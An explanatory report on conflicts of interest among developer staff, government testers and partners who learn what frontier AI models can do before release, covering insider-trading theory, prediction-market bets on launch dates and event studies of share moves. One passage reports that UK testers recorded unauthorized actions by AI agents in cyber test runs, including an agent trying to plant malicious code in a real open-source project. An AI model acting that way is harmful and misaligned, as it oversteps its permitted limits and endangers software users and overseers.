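# Conflicts of interest among people who know what frontier AI models can do before release

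## Who learns what a model can do before the public does

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, build these models and usually test each one for weeks or months before selling it. During testing, a fair number of people learn things that outsiders would pay to know, such as how well the model does on hard tests or when it goes on sale.

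A *capability result* is a finding about what a model can do. It might be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a report from people who tried to make the model misbehave, or a discovery the model has made. Someone who knows a capability result or a release date before it is public has *advance knowledge*. This is unavoidable because someone has to test the model. But testers' shareholdings, friendships and job searches can bias their judgment or tempt them to use what they know.

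### One model's path to release

Anthropic has dated the stages of one model's development, that of Claude Mythos Preview, better than developers usually do. In the model's system card (the long technical document a developer publishes about a new model), Anthropic wrote that signs of very strong general ability appeared while the model was still training. So the researchers who ran the training knew first. They save and test "snapshots" of a model as it develops, which gives them advance knowledge before the model is finished. Nobody outside the developer can date this period of advance knowledge, which may well be longer than any other group's.

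The early signs worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, which spread advance knowledge well beyond the research team. OpenAI has a similar check. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, describes an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. Both checks protect the company from the model, but they don't address what an employee might do with the knowledge.

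Anthropic's testers found that Mythos Preview could, without human guidance, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. This knowledge had financial value, since anyone who learned it early had reason to think it might affect the share prices of software and security companies.

Inside Anthropic, subject experts write up findings like these, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer uses the write-up to judge what the results mean for the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. The company's leaders then used the cyber findings to decide who should get the model. A board of directors would ordinarily hear about such a large decision, though probably in summary. Executives and directors may know less about the raw results than the testers do, but they know the release plan, which is enough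 for some purposes, such as betting on the launch date.

Before publication, Anthropic also gave the model to several external groups, including government bodies, to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An outside research organization and a clinical psychiatrist examined it for a study of its welfare. Anthropic also hires crowd workers, through data-work companies, to rate its models' answers and to attack the models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). A crowd worker may see only a small part of a model and may not know its name, but a benchmark maker who keeps the questions secret and runs the test in person knows the exact score before the public does. Some outside testers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and some get more than 20 business days.

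Anthropic published the system card on April 7, according to *Overview*, a web summary of the document. That was 42 days after staff began using the model, which is about the firmest figure available for how long a developer's employees know what a model can do before the public does.

Unequal knowledge largely continued after April 7. The public got a 244-page document, while a small number of partners got the model itself, for defensive cybersecurity work only, and could see which flaws it was finding and in whose software. Anthropic kept this split for its next generation. In a later system card, it described one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is for a few trusted partners. Early access to the most capable version no longer has an obvious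 end date.

Some customers also get early access in more ordinary launches. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quoted a customer on how the model had done at complex legal tasks in "early testing", so that customer had an opinion of Astra, and presumably a rough idea of its timing, before the announcement. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (September 4, 2026) that a limited set of organisations had access immediately and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

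Developers rarely publish when they tell cloud providers, chip suppliers or investors about a model, so it is harder to establish when these groups learn what it can do. A cloud company that will run a model for customers has to set aside computing capacity for it, so some of its staff must learn of the launch in advance. Chip suppliers can infer something about a model's scale from orders, but little about its abilities. Investors weighing a private funding round will ask what the next model can do, and a developer that wants their money has a strong incentive to show them.

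### Government testers and the officials they brief

In the United States, the main civilian testers work at CAISSI, a center inside the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI, before NIST, the standards institute that houses it, adopted its present name. In 2026, while still called CAISI, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These built on earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, CIO Dive reported, and they also let the government test the models after release.

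On June 2, 2026, President Trump expanded the group of people who can learn about a model's abilities before the public does. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before release. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their cyber abilities. The order expressly rules out reading its provisions on the framework as authority for mandatory licensing.

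The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", not at public release, as people often say. Public release may come much later or never. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then gave partners six weeks before public release, officials would know what the model can do 72 days before the public.

The order also gives the Treasury, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department some part in designing the framework. Officials in any of these offices may hear results in a briefing without using a model themselves. The government can also help choose which companies get early access, so some officials will know which companies were chosen before those companies' shareholders do. A separate provision directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI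 companies and operators of critical infrastructure to confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. People working there will learn which products are vulnerable.

Trump's order makes the access subject to "insider-risk" and nondisclosure requirements, among others. Outsiders can't easily judge what these requirements involve in practice. The White House finalized the framework in August, but CBS News (2026) found on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

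Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Its access has sometimes been extensive. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. A year later, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a body that tested the last model has seen the current one.

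Government testers also learn things a developer would rather not publicize. Ticong wrote that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, in 122 cyber test runs, and that in one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The runs did not mirror commercial use because UK AISI had switched off some safeguards, but a bad result can still move a share price, as a good one can.

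### Conflicts, and what people do about them

A *conflict of interest* is a private interest that could bias someone's official or professional judgment, whether or not it does. A government tester who owns Anthropic shares has one as soon as they are assigned to assess a new Claude model, even if their report turns out to be fair. Having a conflict need not involve wrongdoing, and an employer can deal with it by asking the tester to disclose or sell the shares, or by giving the work to someone else. Slanting the report to protect the shares would be wrongdoing and would call for an investigation.

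Misusing inside knowledge can also create a conflict of interest. A tester with no stake in the model can see a striking result, place a bet that evening, and come back to work the next morning with a reason to want the model released on time.

Three legal terms come up often in discussions of trading. *Material nonpublic information* is information not yet public that a reasonable investor would think important to a trading decision. If an Anthropic engineer learns that the next model has failed a safety test and will ship three months late, that information very likely qualifies, but a one-point gain on an obscure benchmark probably doesn't. *Misappropriation* is trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to the person or body it came from. For example, a red-teamer who has promised OpenAI secrecy might see an unreleased model do the work of an expensive software product, then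 bet against the shares of the company that makes the product. The red-teamer would be breaching a duty to OpenAI, despite owing none to the other company. *Tipping* is passing confidential information to someone else who trades on it, as when an official tells a brother about a briefing and the brother buys shares.

People can misuse advance knowledge by leaking it as well as by trading on it. Leakers often make no money. They pass results to reporters, rivals or friends out of vanity or anger, or because they think the public should know about a danger. That last motive makes leaks harder to judge than trades. A safety-minded public would want some of these disclosures, and a rule strict enough to stop every leak would stop those as well.

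Far fewer people can time the release of a capability result for their own benefit. An executive who holds shares and controls the timing can release a favorable result early or delay an unfavorable one. This may involve no secret trade or broken promise. It is also the hardest of these to prove, because there is nearly always a respectable reason to publish a little sooner or later.

### Why the stakes rose in 2025 and 2026

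Until recently, most people with advance knowledge of a model had no easy way to profit from that knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were private, and their staff could sell shares only occasionally. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has long been publicly traded, but a single model is a small part of Alphabet's business.

SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went public first. It raised $75 billion in its share offering (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, 2026 (Popa, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

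By then Anthropic had filed a confidential draft of its Form S-1, which companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Freedman noted in *Anthropic files for IPO* that a listing would let employees sell equity they had earned. The company listed on November 19 under the ticker ANT. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any offering in history. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon. When investors disagree that much about a company's value, early knowledge of what its next model can do is worth a lot of money.

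Staff could sell 10% of their shares on that first day, as Dina reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (2026). A date like that gives every employee who holds shares a reason to want good news to come out before it and bad news after. This is a conflict of interest in the plain sense above, but it isn't evidence that anyone acted on it.

OpenAI had submitted a confidential S-1 by June 8 but had made no final decision on when to go public (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, pointing to the work still to do on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

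An OpenAI employee can profit without a stock listing, because prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket now list contracts on AI model releases. An *event contract* pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. If "yes" trades at 20 cents on whether OpenAI will release a certain model by the end of the month, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 20%. A buyer at price *p* gains 1 − *p* if the release happens and loses *p* if it doesn't, so a buyer who puts the true chance at *q* expects to make *q* − *p* per contract, before fees. For an employee who has seen the launch schedule, *q* is close to 1. That employee could buy 25,000 contracts for $5,000 and collect $25,000 if the model is released on time. If the employee knew instead that the launch had slipped past the end of the month, "no" contracts at about 80 cents would return a 25% profit.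 By comparison, $5,000 in a listed developer's shares would earn $250 if good news lifted them 5%.

The buyer might not get all 25,000 at 20 cents, because a large order uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up. The price increase limits the profit and can also leave a visible trace.

Much depends on the wording of the market's rules, which define in advance what counts as a release and which source settles the question. If a contract requires that the general public can use the model, a launch like Mythos Preview's, with a published system card but access only for a few partners, would probably settle as "no". Outsiders could correctly interpret every rumor of an imminent launch and still lose to someone who knew access would be restricted.

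## The economic arguments for and against informed trading

An OpenAI employee who has seen the launch schedule and buys "yes" contracts on a launch date makes money and moves the price closer to the truth. Economists and lawyers have argued since the 1960s about whether the more accurate price justifies the profit. *Informed trading* means trading while knowing more than the people on the other side of the trade, so an analyst who reads every public document is also an informed trader. Most of the theory concerns company shares, and some of it applies differently to event contracts.

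### The case for letting insiders trade

Henry Manne, an American law professor, started the modern debate with his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. *Insider Trading and Property Rights in New Information* (Manne 1985) gives a short version of his argument. Suppose everyone thinks a nugget is iron oxide, and then someone discovers that it is gold. The discoverer will pay more for it, and its price will rise toward its true value. In the same way, Manne argued, insiders' trades always push a share price in the correct direction. This matters because investors use share prices to decide which companies deserve capital, and buyers use them to decide which companies to take over.

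Manne also denied that insider trading harms shareholders. Someone who sells shares to pay for a house, not knowing that good news is coming, would have sold on the same day even if insider trading were banned. They would have kept the shares if they had known the news, but a ban wouldn't have revealed it to them.

Manne adopted the economist Joseph Schumpeter's worry that large corporations don't reward entrepreneurs, and thought the profits from trading on new information could be a suitable reward. He also pointed out that very few companies had banned the practice when they were free to choose. If it had hurt shareholders, competition should have pushed companies to forbid it.

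Manne also doubted that a ban could work, because people can profit from a secret by not trading. If an Anthropic employee had planned to sell shares on November 19 but kept them after seeing an excellent unpublished result, a regulator would find no transaction.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a related argument about prediction markets. These markets usually have little trading, but Hanson (2007) argued in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that they need only enough to attract a few informed people. In *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026), Hanson said of insiders, "You want them trading", reasoning that the purpose of the market is to inform decisions. Hanson accepts that organizations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but sees no principled reason to treat prediction markets more harshly than journalists,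 whom society allows to try to uncover those secrets.

The argument that informed trading makes prices more accurate is stronger for event contracts than for shares. A share is a claim on a company's earnings and is useful even when its price is somewhat wrong. An event contract is a side bet, and Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, argue that its price is its only socially valuable product. Their example is the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, when the winner's contract rose from about 2% to 70% in the hours before the announcement. They think the market was working properly and the problem was how the Norwegian institution had guarded its secret.

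Insiders may be less necessary than Hanson supposes, though. Macey and Enriques rely on a study of Polymarket by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which found that about 3% of accounts were responsible for much of the market's accuracy. These traders were active in 78 markets each on average and did well mainly by analyzing public information faster and better than others. That method works for elections but probably works less well for a launch date known only to a developer's staff, so insiders may well make prices on such contracts much more accurate.

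### What everyone else pays

An insider often trades with a *market maker*, a trader who continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Market makers face *adverse selection* because they can't tell who is informed, and some of the people who accept their offers know the prices are wrong. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that adverse selection is enough to create a gap between the two prices, called the *spread*, even if the market maker has no costs and makes no profit.

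Take a contract that pays $1 if a developer releases its next model this month, and suppose the public evidence puts the chance at 50%. One trader in ten knows the answer and trades on it. The other nine are equally likely to buy or sell. If the release is going to happen, the next order is a buy with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55. If it isn't, only uninformed traders buy, and the probability is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a release given that the next trader wants to buy is

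(0.50 × 0.55) ÷ (0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45) = 0.55.

So the fair price for a buyer is $0.55, and the same calculation for a seller gives $0.45. An uninformed trader who buys and then sells at these prices loses the $0.10 spread, or $0.05 on each trade. Out of 100 traders, the ten insiders make an average of $0.45 each and the other ninety lose $0.05 each. Both totals are $4.50, so the market maker breaks even.

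At even odds, the spread is the share of informed traders multiplied by the range of possible values. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) gives the same formula for a market maker who sees every order correctly. If half of the traders were informed, the market maker would sell at $0.75 and buy at $0.25.

In the model, informed trading also makes prices more accurate, as Manne and Hanson want, but uninformed traders pay for the improvement. After one buy, the market maker raises its estimate of the chance of release to 55% and offers to sell at about $0.60 and buy at about $0.50. If the release is really coming, 100 orders will contain on average ten more buys than sells, and a surplus of ten raises the estimate to about 88%.

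Manne was therefore right that some sellers get a better price when insiders trade. After two buys in a row, a seller gets $0.55 instead of the $0.50 they would have got without insiders. But uninformed traders as a group still lose exactly what the insiders gain.

If there are too many insiders, the market can break down. Uninformed traders leave when the spread gets too expensive, which raises the share of insiders and widens the spread again. Glosten and Milgrom found that there may then be no prices at which the market maker can break even, so trading stops until the insiders leave or their information becomes public some other way. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because a contract on a secret launch date might attract so many of the developer's staff that nobody else will trade, leaving it without a useful price.

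Hanson recognized the problem and suggested that better-informed traders announce each trade in advance, perhaps by an hour, so that others could adjust their prices. More recently, he gave Roytburg the advice offered to economics students, that anyone who can't find the fool at the poker table is the fool and should leave.

The harm from informed trading depends on who loses. Wide spreads in the stock market make it more expensive for companies to raise money and for households to save. Macey and Enriques argue that a hobbyist driven off Polymarket loses only some entertainment, and that exchanges have their own reasons to keep customers happy because they depend on trading fees. That seems fair for small bets on event contracts, but not for pension savings invested in newly listed Anthropic shares.

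### The employer's secret and other people's trust

A developer spends a lot of money to find out what its model can do. On the property view that Macey and Enriques defend, that knowledge belongs to the developer, and an employee who trades on it without permission is doing something close to stealing. Once the trades have moved the price, nobody else can profit from the knowledge. Developers have less reason to study their models if they can't keep the benefit of what they learn.

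Trading can also spoil the company's plans. In the 1960s, insiders at the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur bought shares after it found a huge ore deposit. Their purchases risked alerting landowners before the company had finished buying the land. Macey and Enriques think this danger is mostly absent from prediction markets, except in contracts on specific corporate events, such as a merger. A contract on a model's launch looks like another exception, since a rival that sees the price jump can bring its own launch forward.

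Manne could accept that the company owns the information and still oppose a ban, because an owner can give its property away. A company could let staff trade on the information as part of their pay, and Manne complained that the SEC wouldn't let companies choose. Hanson would also have preferred to leave the choice to each firm. Neither argument offers much support for trading by an employee whose company has forbidden it.

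Using trading profits as pay has weaknesses. A trader's profit depends on how surprising the news is and how much money they can stake, which may have little to do with what they contributed. They can also profit as much from bad news as from good news. Uneasy Money's *Henry Manne and the Dubious Case for Insider Trading* (2018) objects that insiders who see trouble coming can profit from the company's decline instead of trying to prevent it. Frontier developers already give staff shares, so the entrepreneurs Manne wanted to reward are rewarded in another way. An official who hears a capability result in a briefing, or an evaluator who measures it, hasn't created the model's value.

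Manne dismissed talk of "the integrity of the market" as rhetoric. The evidence on whether insider trading rules encourage people to invest is mixed. Hanson cited one study suggesting that the rules do, and another suggesting that they lower the value of companies whose managers are hard to supervise.

Informed trading could also damage AI developers' trust in outside evaluators. Developers often choose how much to show evaluators, and if one evaluator traded on a result, developers could respond by showing all of them less. Less outside testing would harm the public much more than bid-ask spreads that are a few cents wider.

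### When the trader can change the outcome

*Moral hazard* arises when a person's financial stake gives them a reason to act differently. It needs separate treatment from the inside knowledge discussed so far because it can also affect someone who has no secret information.

Suppose traders can bet on whether a developer will release a model by June 30. A "yes" contract costs $0.80 and a "no" contract costs $0.20. An evaluator testing the model agrees with the market that the release has an 80% chance of being on time. The evaluator buys 10,000 "no" contracts for $2,000. At those odds, the contracts will pay out $2,000 on average, so the expected profit is zero.

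But the evaluator can ask for two more weeks of testing. If the request would cut the chance of an on-time release from 80% to 40%, it would raise the expected value of the "no" contracts from $2,000 to $6,000, a gain of $4,000 for the evaluator. In general, a person who holds *N* contracts paying $1 each, and can raise the chance of winning by *d*, gains an expected *N* × *d* dollars by doing so, whatever they paid for the contracts.

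The request for more testing may be reasonable. Testers can nearly always find something else worth checking, and the evaluator may sincerely believe that this model needs it. Colleagues who learn of the bet will have no good way to tell whether the request is sincere, and may discount a correct warning. An evaluator who holds "yes" contracts has the opposite incentive, to finish early and overlook a danger, which is worse. The value of *d* is small for an evaluator whom the developer can ignore and close to 1 for the executive who sets the release date.

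Moral hazard also weakens the accuracy argument. When the evaluator buys "no", the price moves toward a delay and the delay then happens, so the forecast looks accurate even though the bet helped cause the delay. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models such traders and gives the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can also influence it.

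People can sometimes directly change the outcome of a bet. Macey and Enriques describe the head of a cryptocurrency exchange who, during an earnings call, read out every word that people had bet would come up. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win weather bets.

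*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a contract that settles on the price of an asset in another market. A manipulator buys the contract and then moves that price. In this model, uninformed traders lose more than the manipulator gains, because their losses also cover the cost of moving the price and a profit for the market maker.

Macey and Enriques tolerate informed trading but are strict about contracts on decisions that one person or a small group controls. They compare these contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which gives the buyer an interest in the stranger's death. Britain made such policies void in 1774 as a precaution. Macey and Enriques would likewise have exchanges refuse to list most contracts of this kind, unless safeguards such as excluding the people involved remove the danger. Contracts on a model's release date seem to fit this category fairly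 well. Hanson's advance announcements would help less, since an evaluator who gives an hour's notice of a trade can still ask for more testing afterward, which could delay the release.

### What a trade gives away

Observers can learn a good deal from a large bet by a new account. In the Glosten-Milgrom example, an anonymous buy raises the estimate from 50% to 55% because only one trader in ten is informed. If observers conclude from a bet's size and timing that the bettor has a 50% chance of knowing the answer, they should raise their estimate from 50% to 75%.

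In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked for signs of insider trading on Polymarket, where anyone can see each account's trades. The group identified 556 accounts, which it called "orcas", that typically made a profitable long-shot bet soon after opening and then went quiet. Landymore's *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026) reports that 152 of them bet on military events, won 97.2% of the time on average and made $8 million. Judging by this description, the group seems to have chosen accounts partly because they had won, which would make the high win rate weaker evidence of insider trading.

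The copying of bets is more worrying. Landymore reports that one orca bet on American military action in Iran hours before the bombing began, and that two other accounts followed with $200,000 and $100,000. Those two accounts may have had their own reasons, but the Anti-Corruption Data Collective reasonably concludes that foreign militaries can watch the same bets. An enemy with a few hours' warning can move its aircraft. Gillison (2026) reported the same concern in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*.

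A trade that reveals a secret can help or harm the public, depending mostly on who can act on the information before the secret stops mattering. If a bet reveals that a model will launch on Tuesday, the developer loses some surprise and its customers can plan better. If an Anthropic tester shorted a software company's shares because Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw in its product, attackers might learn where to look before the company had a patch.

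Trading is a poor way to warn people about a model, even when a developer is hiding a dangerous result, which is the strongest case for disclosure. If the price of a contract that pays out for an on-time launch falls from $0.80 to $0.40, observers can't tell whether the model failed a safety test or the marketing department wanted another month. A reporter can explain what went wrong and withhold details that would help an attacker. Hanson overlooks this difference in comparing trading to journalism.

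An employer may at least learn from an odd trade that it has a leak. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, whose work Macey and Enriques discuss, noted that without the unusual bets on the Nobel Prize, people might not have noticed that the committee's secret had got out. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, also argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Mansour has an obvious interest in saying so, and the public record of a trade doesn't show who made it or where their information came from.

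### What needs measuring

Theory can show that uninformed traders pay for insiders' profits and that anyone who can influence an outcome shouldn't bet on it, but not how large either problem is. How much uninformed traders lose to insiders depends most on the share of traders who are informed.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute about 0.2% of Polymarket's volume to likely insiders, which implies a spread of 0.2 cents at even odds. But the likely insiders appeared in only 6% of markets. If those markets account for 6% of all trading, insiders make up about 3.3% of the volume there, and the implied spread is about 3.3 cents. The spread could be much wider for a few AI contracts.

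The estimates also depend heavily on method. Macey and Enriques cite 967 suspected insider accounts from the study's June version, while *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports 1,950 from an earlier version. Mitts and Ofir warn that a search for long winning records can miss someone who has inside information only once. Macey and Enriques expect most insiders on prediction markets to fit that description, which is part of why they expect little insider trading. Their reasoning applies less to lab staff and regular evaluators, who see one launch after another.

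A narrow bid-ask spread on a developer's shares is also weak evidence that insiders are staying out. Roşu (2022), in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, found that when an asset's value keeps changing, a larger share of informed traders widens the spread at first but not in the long run, because market makers then learn faster from the orders.

Moral hazard is even harder to measure. Trading records might show that an evaluator bought "no" the day before asking for two more weeks. But an investigator would have to know what the evaluator would have asked for without the bet to tell whether it changed the request.

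## How far market prices move on news of AI capabilities

An insider's profit depends on how far a price moves once everyone else learns the news. The average release of a leading model seems to have moved the most exposed shares by about 1%. But a few times, shares in individual chipmakers, software vendors and security firms have fallen by 5% to 17% in a day, and none of these companies had built the model or tool in question. Anthropic listed only in November 2026, so there is little record yet of how its own shares respond.

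### Separating the news from the market

Economists measure these moves with an *event study*. They take a share's actual return on the day of the news and subtract the return they would have expected from the market's movement that day. The remainder is the *abnormal return*:

AR = R − (α + βRm)

Here R is the share's return and Rm is the market's. β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period, such as the 100 trading days ending a month before the news. If the reaction may take longer than a day, they add up the daily abnormal returns over a *window*, such as [0,+5], which runs from the day of the news to the fifth trading day after it.

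A fund of cybersecurity shares fell 4.5% on March 27, 2026, the day after a leak about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model (Nath, *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*, 2026). The S&P 500 fell about 1% that day (ThreatCluster, *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*, 2026). If the fund has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, its abnormal return was −4.5% − (1.2 × −1.0%) = −3.3%, and the general market accounts for about a quarter of the fall.

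Whether 3.3% is a large move depends on how much the fund moves on ordinary days. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a move at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about seven times a year. A single event is usually weak evidence, so researchers prefer to average over many releases.

The estimated effect also depends on the benchmark index. Nvidia makes up a large part of the S&P 500, so a sharp fall in its shares lowers the index too, and subtracting the index's return removes part of the effect.

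### The average release

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks US companies by how closely their share prices had tracked growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. It compares the stock returns of the most exposed fifth of companies with those of the least exposed fifth around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

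Over the [0,+5] window, the most exposed companies outperformed by 1.7%. The releases probably don't explain all of that gap, since these companies also outperformed by 0.34% a week in weeks without a release. After adjusting for five standard risk factors and for momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning), Borri and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.9%, which is borderline statistically significant. Adjusting for the five factors alone gave a gap of 0.7%, which could easily have been chance.

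They also examined 36 releases by other developers, including Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 2. The fully adjusted gap was 0.25%, too small to distinguish from zero. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) used 47 releases to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The differences in returns for Nvidia, Microsoft and other big technology companies were mostly not statistically significant either.

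The evidence from government bonds is also mixed. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that US Treasury yields fell around 30 release dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays no interest until maturity by about 1%. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, while changes around the other 13 were smaller and not significant. Björkegren, who included many more open-weight models, found that yields rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones. The average change across both kinds was roughly zero, so an insider who bought bonds before every release would have roughly broken even.

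An insider can still profit a lot when the average price move is near zero. If half of all releases raise a share price by 3% and the other half lower it by 3%, the average is zero, but someone who knows which kind is coming can make 3% each time. The typical size of the move in either direction would be more useful here, but these averages don't measure it.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning, for less than a twentieth of the price. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost roughly $600 billion in market value, as Nusca (2025) reported. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Even if Nvidia's shares usually moved twice as far as the market, the market's fall would account for only 3 of the 17 percentage points.

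*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes much of the fall to DeepSeek's claims about cost. If developers could train a leading model so cheaply, they might need fewer chips than investors had assumed. The same news was good for some other companies. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that over a [0,+5] window, US companies that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls gained 1.2% relative to those that hadn't. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

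The delay casts doubt on the idea that advance knowledge of R1 was valuable. Anyone could download the model and see its prices on January 20, but according to Taboga, market prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. A DeepSeek employee's head start ended on the 20th. For the next week, the advantage lay with whoever first worked out how investors would interpret the model. A short seller who expected an immediate fall might have given up before it came. Zhao also checked the six trading days before the release and found no significant difference between the two groups of companies.

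DeepSeek is affiliated with a hedge fund, so some of its staff may have had colleagues who were professional traders, but this doesn't show that anyone traded on knowledge of R1 before its release.

The pattern was quite different when Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Investors reacted at once, and the S&P 500 again fell 1.5% over the window Taboga chose. This time Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Microsoft and Alibaba lost less than 1% each, and Xiaomi gained 3.9%. Taboga's explanation is that Kimi K3 was priced like other leading models, so investors learned little from it about demand for chips but a lot about competition among developers. Someone who saw both models' benchmark scores early would have known that both were strong, but would still have had to guess whose shares would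 fall.

Taboga's figures are raw returns, not adjusted for movements in the overall market. Both windows were during earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran.

### Software shares in early 2026

Some investors mostly blamed the fall in software shares on a product that contained no new model. On Friday, January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, handle legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks. The following Tuesday, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18% at one point, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, put the day's losses for Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom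 at more than 15% each. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) describes selling that started with legal and data companies and then spread across the software sector. That order makes it more plausible that the plug-ins caused the fall, since they handled legal work.

The plug-ins' share of the total loss is harder to determine. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) dates the legal plug-in's debut to February 2 and reports that technology shares lost $285 billion in the next 24 hours. If the release was on Friday, as Reuters reported, investors had all of Monday to react and mostly waited until Tuesday. *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (Reuters, 2026) gives a larger loss of about $830 billion over six straight sessions ending on Wednesday, February 4, so the decline had started two sessions before the plug-ins came out. On Thursday,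 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released a coding assistant that put further pressure on the shares, according to Fortune (2026).

Later that month, Anthropic promoted its tools for modernizing COBOL programs, which many banks still depend on. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) is an event study of 31 companies around February 24. Eight companies that sell maintenance or modernization of old systems, including IBM and Accenture, had an average abnormal return of −6.4% over three days. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies averaged −2.6%, although cheaper modernization should have helped them.

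The 6.4% probably overstates how far prices move on capability news in general. The researchers focused on February 24 partly because it separated the groups most sharply, and choosing a date for its large effect tends to exaggerate the effect. They also used seven other software and infrastructure companies to represent the market. If investors were worried about those companies too, the figures show only which companies were hurt more. The researchers call the results exploratory.

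Kahn argues that investors are too pessimistic about software companies. Even if that is true, an insider could have profited by selling short before the news and buying back before investors changed their minds. Early information can therefore be worth money even when investors misread it.

### The Mythos leak

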